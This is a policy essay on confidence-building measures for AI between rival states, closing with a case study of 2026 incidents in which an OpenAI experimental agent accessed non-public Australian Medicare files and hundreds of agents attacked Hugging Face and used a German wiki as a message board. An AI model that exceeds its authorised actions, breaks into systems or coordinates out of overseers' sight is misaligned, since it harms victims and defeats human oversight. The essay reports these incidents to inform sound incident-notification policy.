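The contact points are most useful before anyone knows who is responsible for an attack. A government can say that an attack seems to be coming from a certain network and ask for help stopping it, without accusing the other state of ordering it. The official who receives the message can investigate without admitting anything. By October 2016, however, the United States had already blamed Russia, so a helpful Russian reply would have looked like a confession. An AI arrangement could encourage early questions by using a form limited to technical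 facts, with no section for assigning blame. The objections to using the UN directory for political judgments suggest that many states would prefer such a form.

### Formality or useful habit?

Many of the figures that officials celebrate count participation. In August 2025 the American delegate welcomed several record years for biological returns. UNODA's *How to submit* (2024) advises that a late return is much better than none. That is sensible encouragement for a small health ministry, but it treats filing as the achievement. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach that lets a state begin with only the forms it has information for. This brings in new states, but it also means partial returns count the same as full ones in the total.

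Cyber diplomats have similar worries. France, New Zealand, Ukraine and South Africa were among the delegations that urged the UN working group to carry out its eight measures before adding more. Some warned that adding measures that nobody implements could weaken the existing ones. A government under pressure to act on a new risk may prefer to sign up to a ninth measure, because naming a contact or attending a workshop is easier than reporting an embarrassing incident.

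The main reply is that contacts and habits are worth having before a crisis, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers showed on 11 September 2001. The biological returns may also help the governments that write them. CBW Events observes that compiling a return makes a government check that it knows about all the relevant work under its control. Compiling one also brings together ministries that do not routinely discuss the subject. A government that had to compile a similar return on AI would at least learn which companies to contact.

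This benefit exists whether or not rivals believe the return, so most of the criticism does not apply to it. But it depends on people staying in their jobs, and in the workshop survey, 42 per cent of the officials had worked on the returns for only one or two years. It also depends on voluntary contributions, which largely fund the training and outreach that the support unit credits for much of the rise in returns. Feakes warned that the progress could be reversed if the contributions stopped.

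The reply is stronger for the cyber directory than for the biological forms. A contact who answers test messages and takes part in exercises is practising what an emergency would require, while an official who files a form each April gets such practice only if someone in another country reads it and calls with a question. Most of the surveyed officials seemed to want more of this contact, since 77 per cent saw value in discussing returns together, as the American and Soviet navies discussed each year's encounters at sea. The convention's annual meeting would be a natural place for these discussions, but CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the December 2025 meeting opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections.

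## Proposals for AI confidence-building measures

Proposals for AI-specific CBMs fall into two groups. One covers drones and other military machines that move among foreign forces with little or no human control, and is modeled on the 1972 naval agreement. The other covers general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which private companies build and armed forces can buy like anyone else.

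### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI as ideas to examine, not recommendations. They worried about autonomous systems that work as designed as well as those that malfunction. A human captain ordered to defend a territorial claim without starting a war can use judgment, but an autonomous boat follows its programming even when the situation has changed. If it loses its radio link, nobody can recall it. If it fires, the other side cannot tell whether a leader ordered the shot or a programmer failed to foresee the encounter.

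Horowitz and Scharre's main proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave near foreign forces. States might also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult about incidents, perhaps over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, which governed captures at sea from the twelfth century. Warships and privateers sailed beyond the reach of their governments, much like a drone out of radio contact, so states gave them rules about which ships they could attack, how to identify themselves and how to treat crews and cargo.

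Prize law also shows how a rule can break down when following it is dangerous. Submarines in the First World War had to surface to obey it, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre therefore look for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemy a reason to fight to the end. A state might likewise declare that its drones will never fire first but will return fire. If every state did this and kept its word, nobody would gain by shooting at a drone.

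CBMs for AI drew some interest in China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in February 2020 for US–China CBMs that would include military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that militaries explain how they test AI systems, agree on testing standards and share civilian safety research. Militaries may rush unreliable weapons into service for fear that a rival will do so first, and these measures could discourage that. But a rival that learns to test better will also have weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this and would limit what states share to general descriptions of their procedures.

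### The Reaper over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then struck it. The drone crashed in international waters. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the Russian pilot's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew.

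The agreement requires pilots to use the "greatest caution", which hardly describes flying across another aircraft's path while dumping fuel, but Shugart reads the agreement as protecting only crewed aircraft.

A wider definition probably would not have saved the drone, as Shugart acknowledges in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), because a CBM cannot stop a state that wants to violate it. Like the Soviet frigate crews who rammed American ships in the same sea in 1988, the pilot does not seem to have misunderstood anything. A wider definition would have helped more afterwards. If the two navies were still holding their annual reviews, American officers could have raised the pilot's conduct there, as they did with Soviet harassment in the 1980s.

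Whether drones should have the same protection as crewed aircraft is less clear. Shugart points out that losing a machine arouses less emotion than losing a crew, so rivals may be able to confront each other aggressively with drones and still back down. He describes drones as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A rule that treated an attack on a drone like an attack on a pilot could remove that half-rung, as could the declaration that drones will shoot back.

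CNAS tested the proposals at a workshop in Washington before publishing them. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a participant's account from Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, describes a simulated crisis in 2030. China holds live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, the United States sends forces to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy many autonomous craft. Groups of participants imagined how the crisis would unfold with different CBMs in place. Shugart concluded from such exercises that the measures might not hold in a full-blown crisis, when each side might want to use drones to apply pressure at lower risk.

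Shugart's recommendations let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from most of the rules at any time. This option may make the rules easier to accept, but it means they could lapse in a crisis, when a misreading would be most dangerous. He hopes that following the rules in ordinary times will make such a crisis less likely.

### What the existing rules lack

Shugart compared three existing arrangements with the needs of uncrewed craft: the 2014 US–China rules of behaviour, a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft, and the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. He also examined the international collision rules. The table combines the gaps he found with his proposals and those of Horowitz and Scharre.

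| Matter | The gap | Proposed addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | The 2014 rules and the Code appear to exclude uncrewed warships | State that the rules apply to them |
| Signalling | Uncrewed craft may be unable to use the usual radio frequencies | Agree on frequencies that crewed ships and aircraft can use to reach them |
| Interference | The 2014 rules discourage shining lasers at people but do not mention sensors | Do not blind navigation sensors or disrupt control links |
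| Marking | A craft's appearance does not show how autonomous it is | Use lights, paint, flags or radio broadcasts |
| Responsibility | The collision rules do not settle the duties of remote operators | Define who answers for the craft's behaviour |
| Loss of control | Operators have no agreed way to announce it | Create a signal or message for a craft that has "gone rogue" |
| Seizure and salvage | The promise not to board or salvage military craft without consent does not clearly protect uncrewed ones | Extend the promise to them |

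According to Founders Pledge, the 2014 rules seem to exclude uncrewed craft because they take their definition of a military vessel from the law of the sea and the Code. The United States could close part of this gap without China by declaring that it will treat uncrewed craft as covered. Shugart would start with this declaration, preferably with allies, then seek small amendments with Beijing and only later a broader agreement. He admits that moving first might make China more suspicious. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying the negotiations are "likely to be a tough slog".

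Marking autonomous systems is difficult because the mark is hard to verify. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath proves they are there, but a light meant to signal autonomy proves only that someone switched it on. Horowitz and Scharre recognize this problem and add that the levels of autonomy are themselves unclear, since one craft may have several modes and even its operators sometimes misunderstand them. They warn that a signal that others trust but misread could be worse than no signal.

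Shugart largely avoids the problem by treating remotely piloted and autonomous craft alike. They differ in their software, which nobody can check from a distance, and a remotely piloted drone may switch to autonomous operation when it loses contact. His agreement would focus on what others can observe, such as a craft's position, speed, lights, broadcasts and sometimes its weapons. His recommendation that both sides promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft doesn't fit this approach, because he lists the presence of such weapons among the things that are hard to verify.

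Responsibility for an uncrewed craft also depends on facts that an observer cannot see. The US Navy has used uncrewed boats in the Persian Gulf operated under contract by a private company, Saildrone, and manufacturers have sold identical drones to several countries. An agreement that bound only navies would not cover contractors. States could accept responsibility for private operators, as they do under the 1986 nuclear accident convention, and for any craft operated on their behalf.

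A loss-of-control signal would be useful only if it were believable, because a state could send a drone somewhere on purpose and then call it a runaway. Combining the signal with the rule on seizure might help. If the other side could seize any drone that its owner had declared out of control, an owner who made a false declaration would lose the drone and perhaps its secrets. The owner of a real runaway might then hesitate to report it, so the parties would also need to agree on when to return the drone.

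Horowitz and Scharre had considered closing some areas to autonomous craft, but the riskiest areas are the disputed ones, and a state that keeps its forces out of them may appear to give up its claim. Shugart also proposes a narrower version, in which the two sides define types of area in advance and one or both announce particular areas when tension rises. Drones could still enter these areas, but without weapons.

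### Measures for general-purpose models

The 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab covered the second line most fully. Participants discussed seven measures, which Shoker and colleagues describe in the proceedings. Horowitz and Scharre wrote mainly for armed forces, but many of the workshop's measures depend on companies. The table summarizes the workshop's results by what each measure could do between rival states.

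| Measure | Who acts | What they disclose | Misreading it could prevent | What it leaves unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis hotline | Governments | Who or what caused an event | A machine's error looks like an order | Whether the explanation is true |
| Incident sharing | Companies or governments, perhaps through a third party | Failures, near misses and unexpected behaviour | A known kind of failure looks like an attack | Incidents that nobody reports |
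| Model and system cards | Developers, including those of military systems | Intended uses, limits and test results | Others overrate or underrate a system | Whether the card is accurate |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Developers, and governments that publish material | Where an image, recording or text came from | A forged order looks genuine | Material whose marks someone has removed |
| Joint red teaming | Companies, officials and outside experts | How a model responds to people trying to misuse it | Others misjudge its dangerous abilities | Whatever the testers do not try |
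| Table-top exercises | Officials and experts | How each side would handle an imagined crisis | An emergency procedure looks hostile | What leaders would really do |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Mainly companies | Requests a model should refuse, and tests of whether it does | Laboratories apply different safety standards | Dangers that nobody has discovered |

One argument for hotlines is that it can be hard to separate human decisions from a machine's. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis weapon system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and did not share his view. A hotline would have been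 too slow to save the passengers. It could help a government explain a similar tragedy afterwards, although the other government would have to take its word that the tragedy was unintended. Workshop participants also worried that, in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis messages between the other two.

Participants did not settle which kinds of incidents should be shared, with examples ranging from a model that reveals a new ability to design a dangerous chemical to a large disinformation campaign that uses an ordinary model. They also left open why companies would report incidents, and how a scheme could ensure accuracy while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Existing public databases relied mostly on journalists. Participants suggested a body like the emergency response teams that handle network attacks, and noted that other industries use anonymous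 data and trusted third parties.

A system card is a public document in which a developer explains what a model is for and how it performed in tests. The proceedings illustrate the need for system cards with the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon used in combat in Libya. That description led to a long argument among specialists. A card might have shown them what the drone could do, but not which mode the operators chose that day. Another weakness is that cards for language models often describe the original model, while outsiders can use only a version the company has since modified.

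Provenance tools address forgeries such as the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Some methods attach a cryptographic record of a file's origin and later edits. Watermarks, which hide a pattern in the content itself, are easier to defeat. Rewording a text can erase its watermark, and compression can remove some image watermarks. People can also make an authentic recording look artificial by adding a watermark.

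It is more practical for governments to mark their own statements than to expect a state that forges a video to label it. According to the proceedings, governments could do this unilaterally. If a government always signed its official videos, an unsigned order to surrender would immediately be suspicious. This is one of the workshop's better ideas for rivals because it doesn't require the forger's cooperation.

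The cooperative measures need more trust. One is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. The workshop's international precedent was Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre, which in 2022 drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries. That turnout is little evidence that rivals would take part in a similar exercise, and Shoker and colleagues concede that even simulations are hard to organize where trust is low. The law can also prevent tests of the most dangerous knowledge. American export rules restrict sharing some weapons-related information with foreigners, so many laboratories test with information that is not controlled.

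Participants also doubted that the usual incentives would work. A smaller country might accept monitoring in return for data and testing facilities, but the United States and China already have plenty of data. Officials who do not know what their own country's companies have built can hardly reassure another government about it.

### What states said they would accept

UNIDIR studied confidence-building measures from governments' perspective. In the first phase of this work, UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) mapped the risks that CBMs might address, separating the faults of AI systems themselves, such as unreliability and vulnerability to attack, from their effects on global security. In May 2024, the institute presented ten possible measures to diplomats from every UN regional group, who scored each from 1 to 4 for both political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas reports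 the average scores.

The most acceptable measure was a public commitment to write a national AI strategy, which scored 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Agreed principles for particular high-risk uses of AI, perhaps in a politically binding document, scored 3.6 for impact but 3.2 for acceptability. The diplomats seemed to prefer commitments that required little of them. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that could escalate scored well on both, at 3.4 and 3.5, and required no commitment beyond taking part. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons, the measure closest to an autonomous incidents agreement, scored 3.0 and 3.2. Some states may have marked it down because they want a binding treaty on such weapons and fear that a code would weaken their case.

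The proposal for a new UN expert group on CBMs for AI received the lowest scores, 2.5 and 2.7. Small delegations struggle to attend existing meetings, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Puscas cautions that the results only illustrate the views of participating states. Small differences between the scores should be given little weight.

The measures that the diplomats scored in the survey also did not include a hotline or a duty to notify others of AI incidents. Incident reporting and a mechanism for signalling unexpected behaviour by an AI system came up in discussion, but the scores cannot show how governments would have ranked the kind of channel that the United States and China later agreed to form.

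Some participants thought the lack of an agreed definition of AI might block progress. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. This is a good answer for talks between militaries or visits to a launch site, but it is less convincing for incident notification, where officials must decide whether a particular event qualifies.

### Can anyone observe software?

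If confidence depends on observation, both lines of proposal face a serious objection, because a government cannot see the program inside a rival's autonomous boat or the inner workings of its AI models. A naval officer, by contrast, can see another ship turn towards him and film the manoeuvre for the annual review. Horowitz and Scharre themselves call hidden programming a major hurdle for verifying arms control.

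They reply that an agreement can regulate conduct, which others can see, without regulating the code. Similarly, the 1972 agreement required American officers to know only how close a Soviet captain came and where he pointed his guns, not what orders he carried. Their reply is convincing for a drone's everyday behaviour, because repeated encounters would show whether it keeps its distance and answers signals.

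A craft's record of past behavior is weaker evidence for rare events. CNAS's 2024 report lists a craft's response to an attack or a very close approach among the things that cannot be verified. A promise that a drone will never shoot first therefore rests on trust until someone tests it. Software updates make the record even less reliable, because a new version may behave differently from the one that behaved well for years.

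General-purpose models are harder to monitor because much of what they do happens on a company's own computers. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposes that states exchange the results of red teaming and evaluations of these models. Such results describe what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. The paper compares this exchange to the missile launch notices between Washington and Moscow.

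They also argue that a government's claim that a weakness caused an accident is more believable if the government had already disclosed the weakness. In the example of the AI agent in a foreign hospital's computers, a government that had shared a test report months earlier, showing that such agents sometimes escape, would have a better case than one that first mentioned the problem after the intrusion. But a state could also disclose a real flaw and later blame it for an attack it had ordered, because the earlier report would make an accident plausible without proving that one had happened.

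Shoker and colleagues accept that tests give only a partial view, because people cannot put enough questions to a very large model to reveal everything it can do. A rival also has to trust that the tested model is the one in use. AI safety institutes have since tried joint testing, which lets them compare methods as well as results.

States could reveal less and describe only their procedures. The workshop proceedings suggest that a government might publish its minimum performance standards, specify which capabilities require extra approval, and name the officials who give it. This would protect trade secrets. *Trust by Design* similarly recommends building trustworthiness and ethical standards into military AI from development to use. In both cases, a rival could read the policy but not easily tell whether anyone followed it.

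So the objection holds for intentions and hidden abilities, and these replies only reduce the problem. It is weaker against measures that deal with events, because the victim of an intrusion or a collision may have its own evidence.

### From long lists to incident notices

More recent proposals concentrate on AI incidents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's provisional recommendations, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, call for a "lightweight, but formalized" system for notification and information sharing. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for incident notification, and review incidents afterwards. These functions do not include content provenance, which was prominent in 2023.

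These proposals address what counts as an incident, a question the workshop had left open. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), written for American policymakers, defines incidents by the harm they cause rather than the technology involved. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* instead lists types of incidents, including theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and failures of biological safeguards.

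Those three are fairly specific, but the list also includes "behaviors outside intended limits", which could cover a chatbot giving a rude answer. If officials had to report every such event, the serious ones would soon be hard to find among the trivial ones. A bilateral channel would do better to start with a few kinds of event that the other country could confirm, such as an intrusion into its hospitals or power grid.

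The 2023 workshop deliberately left out cyber risks because they already had their own legal and diplomatic forums, but later proposals start with them. An article published by Tsinghua CISS describes misuse by non-state actors as the best opening for US–Chinese cooperation and suggests CBMs to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also begins with cybersecurity and biological misuse, as risks that both sides already recognize. Including cyber risks is sensible because AI agents do much of their work through computer networks, and a scheme that excluded cyber incidents would not cover an escaped agent.

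Recent authors are also more careful about what to share. In 2024 Shoker and colleagues thought states that trusted each other enough might eventually exchange red-team prompts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes this for the United States and China. It says neither side should explain how it tries to make models reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. This limit is reasonable, because a prompt that exposes a weakness in one model may work on another. But it makes test results harder to check, because the other side would learn that a model had failed but could not repeat the test.

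Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical officials without trading concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had some trust. This approach would make talks easier to begin, but it would not by itself create a duty to warn anyone.

Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue on the US–China maritime consultations, which they cite as evidence that the two countries can keep talking when meetings are regular, narrow and useful to both. Beijing suspended those consultations from 2022 to 2024, which is a reason for caution. The proposed dialogue would include technical officials and company representatives, and would have separate subgroups for military and non-military matters. If Beijing cancelled military meetings again, the civilian subgroups might continue. To make that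 more likely, the two governments could agree at the outset to keep sending incident notices even if meetings are suspended.

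## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal as a test of incident notification

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into non-public files on an Australian government website. The case closely resembles the earlier example of an escaped agent in a foreign hospital's computers, except that the United States and Australia are allies. OpenAI took almost three months to tell anyone in Australia. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament and OpenAI's own account give dates for most of that delay, so the case shows where notification can stall.

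### From a research task to a parliamentary hearing

The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model it did not plan to release. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and took actions OpenAI had not authorized, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement.

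Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent entered the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, 83 days later by Australian dates. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days, but mixes an American date with an Australian one.

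OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The company reported a "security vulnerability", described what the model had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Agency staff found the email during a routine inbox check on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

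Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and called the way it did so unacceptable (McGuirk, *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*, 2026). He also said investigators would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologized the following week and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better".

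On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

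Both explanations are plausible, but the wait did not make the notice accurate. OpenAI's email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys that open other systems. IT-Online's version of the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A short warning in August, followed by corrections, would have helped Services Australia more than a fuller one in September that still contained a mistake. Kwon made a similar point at the hearing, saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

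OpenAI also had earlier opportunities to notify the Australian government. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for roughly three weeks by then. It is unclear whether Altman knew and missed an easy chance to warn a senior minister, or whether the company had failed to pass the report up to him.

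OpenAI publicly conceded on 5 September that it needed to be more transparent about unintended AI behaviour, after a press report that its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents and said it was working with dozens of government agencies worldwide, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). It sent the Medicare email within five days. The press report may have led OpenAI to send the email sooner, but the published timeline doesn't prove that.

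### The victim spoke first at Hugging Face

The first notice of the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data, came from the victim. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, describes a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

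Identifying them required more than naming one model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI later found that the same incident had affected accounts on four other public services, and it had disclosed this by 30 July, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). If a developer waited to find every victim before warning any of them, discoveries like these would delay the first warning.

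When the Australian Signals Directorate published its notice about the Hugging Face breach on 24 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

### Where the time went

Notification requires someone to detect the event, work out which model was responsible, and tell people in the company who can decide to disclose it. The company may then report to its home government and warn the state whose systems the agent entered. The table lists these steps separately, but in practice they overlap.

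| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | By OpenAI, up to 54 days after the access | By Hugging Face, which announced the breach three days after the attack ended |
| Attribution to a model | Little or no delay, because OpenAI found the access in its own records | Four days after the victim's announcement |
| Internal escalation | At least 29 days from the security team's record to the email | OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them |
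| Report to the home government | Date unclear | Date unclear |
| Warning to the affected state | Email on 10 September; national coordinators informed nine days later | The main victim was an American company that already knew |

Detection took the most time in the Medicare case. Services Australia's systems missed the access, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the access only because it had started reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Australia's warning therefore depended partly on Hugging Face, an unrelated company, noticing an attack and disclosing it publicly.

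Searching old records is slow and expensive. Information Age reported that by the time of the hearing, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialized processors to review about 50 petabytes of data. The review went back to November 2025. The company had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving an Australian government website.

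Monitoring agents in real time should shorten the delay much more. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and called in staff for an urgent review. It has also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. Kwon credited real-time monitoring for OpenAI's warning to the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another hack, in the week before the hearing. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and it came at a time of national attention.

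The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse than the 54 days before that record, because OpenAI could not have warned Australia about something it had not noticed. After 12 August, it knew which model was involved and which agency the model had entered, so the remaining delay was its own choice. Four days were enough to identify hundreds of agents after the Hugging Face announcement, but a victim was already publicly asking what had happened, and a government agency cannot apply that pressure if it does not know it is a victim.

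Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI was unwise to send a warning about a foreign AI agent in a government system to a public inbox, but after the agency read the email, the warning took another eight days to reach the officials who coordinate national responses. A named point of contact could have saved most of that time. The UN's cyber directory would not have given OpenAI one, because it is only for governments.

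### Which visits deserved a warning?

OpenAI's statement covered four Australian agencies, and the differences between their cases show how hard it is to set a notification threshold. At Services Australia, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files. Few people would dispute that a government should be notified of such activity.

The other three are less clear. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the model used a public mapping tool, which returned some technical settings and logs along with the figures. At Victoria's health department, agents retrieved survey statistics and configuration data, and OpenAI could not tell whether they were meant to be public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, agents tried and failed to get past access controls. The material they did download appears to have been public.

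A rule that covered only successful intrusions would have left out the failed attempt at the institute, although the timeline in the tabled documents suggests that this attempt was the best early warning available. The agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing there, so a monitor that stopped agents after a failed attempt might have prevented the breach. But Services Australia took five days to confirm one genuine report, so it could hardly have coped with a notice of every blocked request. It would be more practical to quickly warn the affected government about entry into non-public systems and to report near misses in regular batches.

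None of the four visits exposed an individual's medical or crime records, as far as OpenAI has found. Albanese called the Medicare incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but added that this did not make it unimportant. A notification threshold based on harm to people would probably have excluded the incident, even though it set off a national inquiry. For a warning between states, whose system the agent entered matters more, much as notification under the nuclear convention depends on whether a release could affect another country.

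### Reporting duties in force or on the way

Four sets of rules might apply to an incident like this one. Three are aimed at AI developers, and their deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so those deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered this one.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the largest models and covers "critical safety incidents" of four kinds:

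- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

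A developer has 15 days from discovery to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text largely follows California's definition of an incident, but gives large developers only 72 hours to report to the state after determining that one has occurred.

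The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents under the act include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

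China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require the operator of the affected network to report. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident above a set level of severity, central government bodies have two, and most other operators have four. Officials grade incidents by measures such as the length of an outage, the number of people whose data leaked and the financial loss.

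### The Medicare case under each rule

The next table applies these rules to the Medicare incident as if each had covered it. Time in the table runs from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI's security team could have discovered the access.

| Rule | Would the incident qualify? | Latest date for a first report | Who would receive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | 27 August | California's emergency office |
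| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reason | 15 August | New York State |
| EU act and code | Doubtful, because OpenAI had not released the model | 17 August, as a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office |
| China's incident rules | Probably too minor | Hours after the portal's operator noticed | Chinese authorities |

OpenAI's email would have missed all of the first three deadlines, but it probably would not have broken any of these laws. In California, the most relevant category is deception against the developer. The model took actions that OpenAI had not authorized, but OpenAI's account does not describe it as deceiving the company. A lawyer could try to argue that an agent that breaks into a government portal shows an increased risk of a much larger attack, but would also have to explain how the model had subverted OpenAI's own controls.

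The European act may not cover OpenAI's model, which was experimental and for internal use only. The act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those a company puts on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. California's law, by contrast, also covers models that a developer only uses internally. A rule on escaped agents should cover unreleased models, since developers may test them with fewer safeguards than the products they sell, as OpenAI did here.

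Under China's approach, Services Australia, not OpenAI, would have had to report the incident. This works when the victim notices the incident, as Hugging Face did. In the Medicare case, the reporting period would have started in September, after OpenAI's email. The Chinese rules also mainly cover damage to networks inside China, so they do not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its agent had entered a foreign network.

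None of the four requires a developer to warn the government of the country where the harm occurred. California allows its officials to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. Its 24-hour rule does not say that the "appropriate" authority must be American, so a developer might reasonably read it to include foreign police in a life-threatening emergency abroad. Nothing in the Medicare case came close to such an emergency.

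The European rules make American companies report to a foreign authority because those companies sell their models in Europe. The report goes to the regulator of that market even if the affected computer is somewhere else. If an agent entered a Brazilian hospital's computers, the AI Office might hear about it within five days while the Brazilian government heard nothing. Still, the rules show that a government does not need Washington's help to demand notice from an American company that does business on its territory.

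### Australia's answer

Australia intends to use that power. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is that it explore protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties.

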